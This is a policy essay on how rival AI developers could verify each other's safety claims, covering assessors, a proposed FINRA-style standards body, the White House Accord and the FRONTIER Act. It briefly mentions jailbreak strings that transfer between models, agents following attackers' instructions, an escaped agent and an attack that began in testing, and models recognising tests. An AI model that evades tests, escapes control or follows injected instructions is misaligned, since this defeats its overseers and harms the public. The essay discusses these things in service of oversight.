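As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a rival, this is the most important gap. The assessments cover the models, the training and the tests, so Anthropic could learn a lot from them about how OpenAI's models misbehave and still not know whether OpenAI had kept a particular promise. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closest to such a check, by looking at how OpenAI uses test results when it decides whether to release a model.

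### Can a rival trust an assessor its competitor chose?

An assessor that depends on a developer has reason to be lenient. It may want another contract or need access to the next model to stay relevant. Refusing payment removes only the first motive. Commercial ties can extend to a possible acquisition. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, thezvi writes, citing The Information, and Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

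There is good evidence from pollution regulation that the way companies hire auditors affects the auditors' honesty. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, the auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

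A month-long audit of an AI company would be harder to repeat than a pollution reading in Gujarat, which an inspector can redo in an afternoon. Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from, whereas few organisations can assess a frontier model. Assigning auditors at random would do less good with only three candidates, particularly if one already worked for a competitor.

Defenders of company-paid assessors reply that accreditation and publication rights can make these assessors independent. They note that public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. An accreditation body could set rules on conflicts of interest and exclude any assessor that broke them, so an assessor would lose far more by hiding a bad result than by losing one client. If assessors had the right to publish their findings, developers could not suppress results they disliked.

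Some of this already exists in a weak form. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, and Transluce will use it to document its own conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also asked assessors in September to give it time to fix problems before they publish. The request is fair if the period has a fixed end.

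But losing accreditation matters little to assessors if nobody requires them to have it. Signatories of the White House Accord promised to have external auditors by the end of 2026, but Mondaq points out that the accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for those auditors and does not require them to publish anything. Illinois will go further with SB 315, which requires audits from 2028 and so will make developers less able to avoid one by refusing an assessor's terms. The law will help rivals most if auditors also have to meet independence standards and can examine specific promises. Rivals would learn very little from an audit that only confirms that a company has a safety policy.

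Publication rights seem more useful than accreditation in the short term, because one contract can grant them. A rival should check what the assessor could have published if it had found a problem. A favourable report is weak evidence if the developer could have removed the finding without anyone knowing. If the assessor had to disclose every refusal and redaction but reported none, that is some evidence that the developer cooperated. Unfavourable findings are easier to believe in either case, since an assessor that depends on a developer has little reason to invent them.

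Two developers could also appoint an assessor together. Each would pay half the cost, and neither could dismiss the assessor alone. They would agree on one question, such as whether either company had used a certain kind of model internally before testing it. The assessor would investigate both companies and tell each one whether the answer for the other was "yes", "no" or "unable to tell". The companies would not have to show each other any documents. If a developer obstructed the work, the assessor would probably answer "unable to tell" about that developer.

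METR would be an obvious candidate for assessor because it already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But The Straits Times notes that AI companies worry evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. The assessor could reduce that risk by using a separate team for each company and letting only a few people see both sets of findings.

### Which exchanges need checking

Vulnerability reports need hardly any verification, because the recipient can try the attack on its own model. If the report is wrong, the recipient loses only an afternoon of an engineer's time. Tests that a rival runs itself on a released model also need hardly any verification. If the model is unreleased, the rival also has to repeat some of its tests on the version that goes on sale.

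Members of an incident-data exchange can check whether a reported incident is useful, but they cannot see what another member left out. They can start without verification, as the Frontier Model Forum's members did, because a few honest reports are better than none. They will need verification if they begin to suspect one another of withholding incidents. An assessor could then compare random samples of each member's logs with what that member reported.

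Some safety commitments also work without verification because the company benefits from keeping them. A developer that promises to protect its weights from thieves loses a valuable product if it breaks its word. Its rivals still care how well it does this, since a stolen model could endanger everyone, but they have less reason to suspect deliberate cheating.

A pacing agreement needs verification from the first day, because a developer that cheated could gain a lead before anyone noticed. Developers could check a high limit on the size of training runs sooner than any other part of the agreement, if they let an auditor see the records of every data centre they use. To check a ban on internal use, evaluators would need the right to search all the relevant logs and speak to any employee, which OpenAI's November agreements do not give them. A developer that stopped using its best model to do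 research would therefore still have to trust OpenAI to do the same.

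## Whether a standing body or a government has to come first

Developers can share information about incidents, test each other's models and admit assessors under separate contracts. Five companies would need ten contracts to cover every pair, and ten companies would need 45. A single agreement that every company signs, like the Frontier Model Forum's, avoids the need for so many contracts. But someone still has to keep it up to date and decide what it means when two members disagree.

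A permanent organisation could define "incident" for all its members, so that they count incidents the same way. It could accredit auditors, which would save each developer from vetting every auditor and make it harder to hire a lenient one. A newcomer could apply to the organisation instead of persuading five rivals one by one. If one member suspected another of withholding a report, the organisation could investigate before the two stopped sharing.

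Two or three developers who know each other can cooperate for a while without a standing body or a government. The need for either grows as more developers join and as members have more to gain by cheating.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a standards body when Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its planned functions appear in 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*:

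- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- working out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice; and
- accrediting auditors.

Common rules would also settle which incidents count as serious and what expertise and security a testing organisation needs, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*.

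The working group has considered several people to lead the Authority, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government's testing institute, CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Both scientists know the field well, but they have potential conflicts of interest because the Authority might accredit METR and would assess OpenAI.

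The group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this, and some members doubt it has the resources to keep up. The group had not settled the terms of membership either. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, but that the Authority could include them later if their models became capable enough. Since the Authority would set that threshold, three companies could end up deciding when their competitors need to be evaluated.

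As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members. The companies' timetable runs into 2027, so they may still be working on it.

The three companies had originally wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create one, but dropped the idea after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government acted further. This is partly why the industry body is coming first.

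### How FINRA gets its power

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates US brokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. It pays for this mainly with fees from its members.

Brokers cannot easily avoid FINRA, because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary brokers. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses practically all its business.

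FINRA in turn answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. A new rule normally goes through four steps:

1. FINRA drafts the rule and files it with the SEC.
2. The SEC publishes the draft so that brokers, investors and anyone else can comment.
3. The SEC approves or rejects it. Among other things, it considers whether the rule protects investors and whether it restricts competition more than necessary.
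4. FINRA enforces the rule. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a broker until the SEC reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not make the final decision on who may stay in business.

As reported, the Standards Authority would have voluntary membership and no government agency above it. Members of a voluntary body can leave as soon as a rule costs them more than membership is worth. In an invented example, membership is worth $50 million a year to a developer because customers trust it more, and the body demands six weeks of extra tests on a model that would earn $10 million a day. The delay would cost the developer $420 million, so it would leave, and the threat of expulsion would not stop it.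 A voluntary body can therefore enforce cheap rules much more easily than expensive ones.

Outsiders can make membership worth more. If banks and hospitals bought AI only from members, leaving could cost a developer far more than $420 million. The nuclear operators' institute had this kind of outside help from the industry's insurer and from a regulator that could close a plant.

A body with no government above it may also favour its own members. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided certain prices for many popular shares, which raised the cost of trading for investors. FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, was supposed to police those dealers. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to do so, and the NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better supervision. The NASD had failed for years even though membership was compulsory and a federal agency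 oversaw it. A standards body for AI would be at least as likely to fail, and it is not clear who would notice and correct the failure.

Compulsory membership without oversight would be worse than having neither. A small developer can ignore an unfair voluntary body, but it would have to obey one that decided who may sell AI, even if three of its competitors ran it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary pact with President Trump. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It has four layers:

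1. Each company has internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An external auditor monitors the safety of the models.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews whether the company is complying.

The text is only 308 words long, and when reporters asked, the White House did not explain how it would monitor compliance, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, points out that the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

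The Accord has no legal force of its own. The FTC can sometimes sue a company that deceives its customers by breaking a public promise, but the Accord's wording is so general that the FTC would struggle to prove a company had broken it.

The companies and the administration met on 3 December to agree on dates, which CNA (2026) lists.

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for introducing the controls |
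| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates are useful because outsiders can check some of them. By New Year, anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But a company can meet the deadline with an inexperienced auditor, and the promise about the board is only to aim for a meeting. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls the gap a "giant loophole". The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

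All four layers operate within one company or through a contractor it hires, so a signatory could carry out the whole Accord without sending any incident reports to a rival.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, which would put much of this into law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers, each of which adds duties to those of the tier before. The figures for revenue and spending cover the previous three years.

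| Tier | Who belongs to it | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit, register, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
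| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion | Keep a licensed verification organisation that can see unredacted records at any time |

The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The lowest tier has no minimum revenue, so a company that trains a huge model before selling anything would still have to report incidents.

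A new official in the Commerce Department would license the verification organisations, much as the Standards Authority would accredit them privately. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 days on a full one. Renewing a 90-day order would require a new finding. A developer that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

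Under the July version, states could not add their own requirements on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. AVERI, a research institute, praised the bill but asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases. Displacing them sooner could leave a gap, because the department would have 180 days just to write the main rules.

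On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues' summary of Politico's reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

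The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so somebody will have to introduce it again. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and about 290 representatives. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

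Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began in a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

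### Four views of who should make the rules

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States set up an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He wanted the industry to provide most of the money so that the organisation could hire excellent engineers and run large tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The best argument for his plan is that companies can pay salaries that a government agency cannot, and can change a test within days when a model learns to recognise it. An industry body could also work out what a good audit looks like before Congress makes audits compulsory. But Hassabis called for a body with US backing, possibly a public-private partnership, and the plan that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now working on doesn't have that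 backing.

David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, called the Accord "no substitute for hard law". A law covers companies that would never volunteer, and it can punish those that volunteer and then back out. It can also give auditors a right to see records, whereas today their access depends on what each developer will sign. Amodei, who runs a company such a law would bind, now also argues that only a law can make everybody comply.

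Robinson is worried because developers now produce new generations of models within weeks. This speed makes voluntary promises riskier, but it also creates a problem for legislators. If a generation lasts eight weeks, developers could build three more in the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for its main rules. A good law would therefore set fixed duties and let officials update the tests.

Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body overseeing them all, according to ETV Bharat. This makes it clear whom to blame, because a developer cannot excuse a dangerous product by pointing out that it passed the industry's test. Companies that use different methods are also less likely to all miss the same danger. Some companies do act alone. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its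 next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Meta could sign the Accord without contradicting Zuckerberg's view, since each signatory checks itself. His approach works less well when a failure mostly hurts people who have no contract with the developer and may not know which model harmed them.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Audits burden small developers more because large ones can spread the cost over billions of dollars of sales. If the large companies also write the test, they may choose one that suits their existing systems.

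David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, makes a similar argument against Amodei's proposals for a law. He thinks fixed costs would crush the many small companies that adapt models for businesses. The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act should exempt most of them. But the bill counts both a model's original training and any "substantial modification" towards the 10²⁶ operations, so a start-up that adapted a very large downloaded model might become a frontier developer, depending on how the department defined "substantial modification".

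Cohere has since signed a different set of commitments, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". It did so in November with Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and six other companies, and six governments also support the call. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. This suggests that Gomez means what he says, and that smaller developers will accept common rules if they are included from the start. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign.

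### Incident data without everybody

An incident exchange is still useful if Meta stays out, but its members have to decide whether to warn Meta about a flaw. They should warn it if the flaw is urgent, because an escaped Meta agent could attack any of them, and the public might blame the whole industry. But if non-members received everything, developers would have little reason to join. Members could therefore warn anyone whose model is at risk, but share their detailed analyses and test sets only with each other.

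Small developers have the most to gain from joining, because few of them can afford a large team to look for flaws. An exchange could answer part of Gomez's complaint by admitting any developer that protects the reports properly and basing its fees on revenue.

Anyone can download and run a copy of an open-weight model, so warning its developer helps fix the next version but not the copies people already have. Members should also warn the companies that host those copies, because they can add filters or take the model down. Members can learn from open models even if the developer never talks to them. In 2023, researchers led by Andy Zou found that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards on open models often worked on closed ones such as ChatGPT too.

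Sharing warnings with a Chinese developer is riskier because, since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security flaws to a ministry within two days of learning about them. It is unclear how far these rules apply to AI models, but a member that warns a Chinese rival should assume that the Chinese government may read the warning. The member could fix its own model first, or leave out details that would help an attacker. Chinese developers can still contribute by publishing incidents, as Moonshot AI has done.

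So an incident exchange that includes outsiders can survive without a standing body or a new law. A law could make developers report incidents to a government, but the published summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention passing those reports on to rivals. Zuckerberg's approach helps least here, because a developer that quietly fixes its own model protects its own customers but not those of a competitor whose model has the same flaw.

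### Testing a model whose maker stays out

If Meta refuses to have its models tested, rivals can still test the released ones as customers, with the filters on.

They can do more with an open-weight model because they have the model itself. In 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek by running the weights on its own computers, which did not require DeepSeek's permission. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, twelve times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions from an attacker.

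Such a test comes too late because the maker of an open model cannot recall the copies after a bad result, whereas the maker of a closed model can change it for all customers. Testing before release therefore matters most for open models that are close to the frontier. The Standards Authority would probably leave many developers of open models out of its first round. That makes sense while their models are less capable, but it would be a serious gap if those models caught up.

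A government can close part of that gap by requiring developers to pass independent tests before they can do business. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for this, with a new regulator and significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The rules would apply to every frontier developer, American or Chinese, that wants to operate there. The government has not published a draft or said which models it would cover. A developer that only posts its weights on a foreign website might not count as operating in Australia. A developer that disliked the rules could also give up the Australian market more easily than the American or European one.

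Developers can begin testing each other's models without a standing body, though one would help once there are many auditors and their quality varies. A law becomes necessary when a developer with a dangerous model refuses to let anyone test it before release.

### Slowing down while a rival does not

A pacing agreement can work without every developer only as long as its members are far enough ahead of the outsiders. If members with a six-month lead stop for three months while an outsider keeps its pace, their lead falls to three months, and if they stop for seven, the outsider overtakes them.

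Amodei's proposals for legislation include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new model to build the next one. At worst, two waits of 90 days would use up a six-month lead. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. An outsider that copies the leaders' models would also slow down somewhat when the leaders did. But nobody knows by how much, and executives who are unsure of their lead will probably assume the worst.

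Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have suggested that developers agree on shared limits to how capable AI may become, and prove their safeguards before passing each one. A single company outside the agreement can defeat such a limit even more easily, by building what the others have agreed not to build.

The Standards Authority could not make Meta slow down, and Zuckerberg's approach would leave the decision to him. A US law could bind Meta, SpaceX and the three companies that want the Authority. The FRONTIER Act would not be enough, because an emergency order under it would stop one developer's model and leave its rivals free to continue, unless the Secretary found that their models also posed an imminent risk. Congress would have to pass something closer to Amodei's proposal, with the same waiting period for everyone.

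A US law could also prohibit American developers from publishing the weights of a model above a certain capability. The law would have to be in force before the release, since no court order can get every copy deleted afterwards.

Congress can ban Chinese developers' products from the American market and restrict the chips they buy, but it cannot order them to stop training. Without Chinese participation, American developers could slow down for weeks or perhaps a few months without losing their lead, depending on how large it is. For a longer slowdown, Washington would first need an agreement with Beijing that both governments could verify. Hassabis has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.
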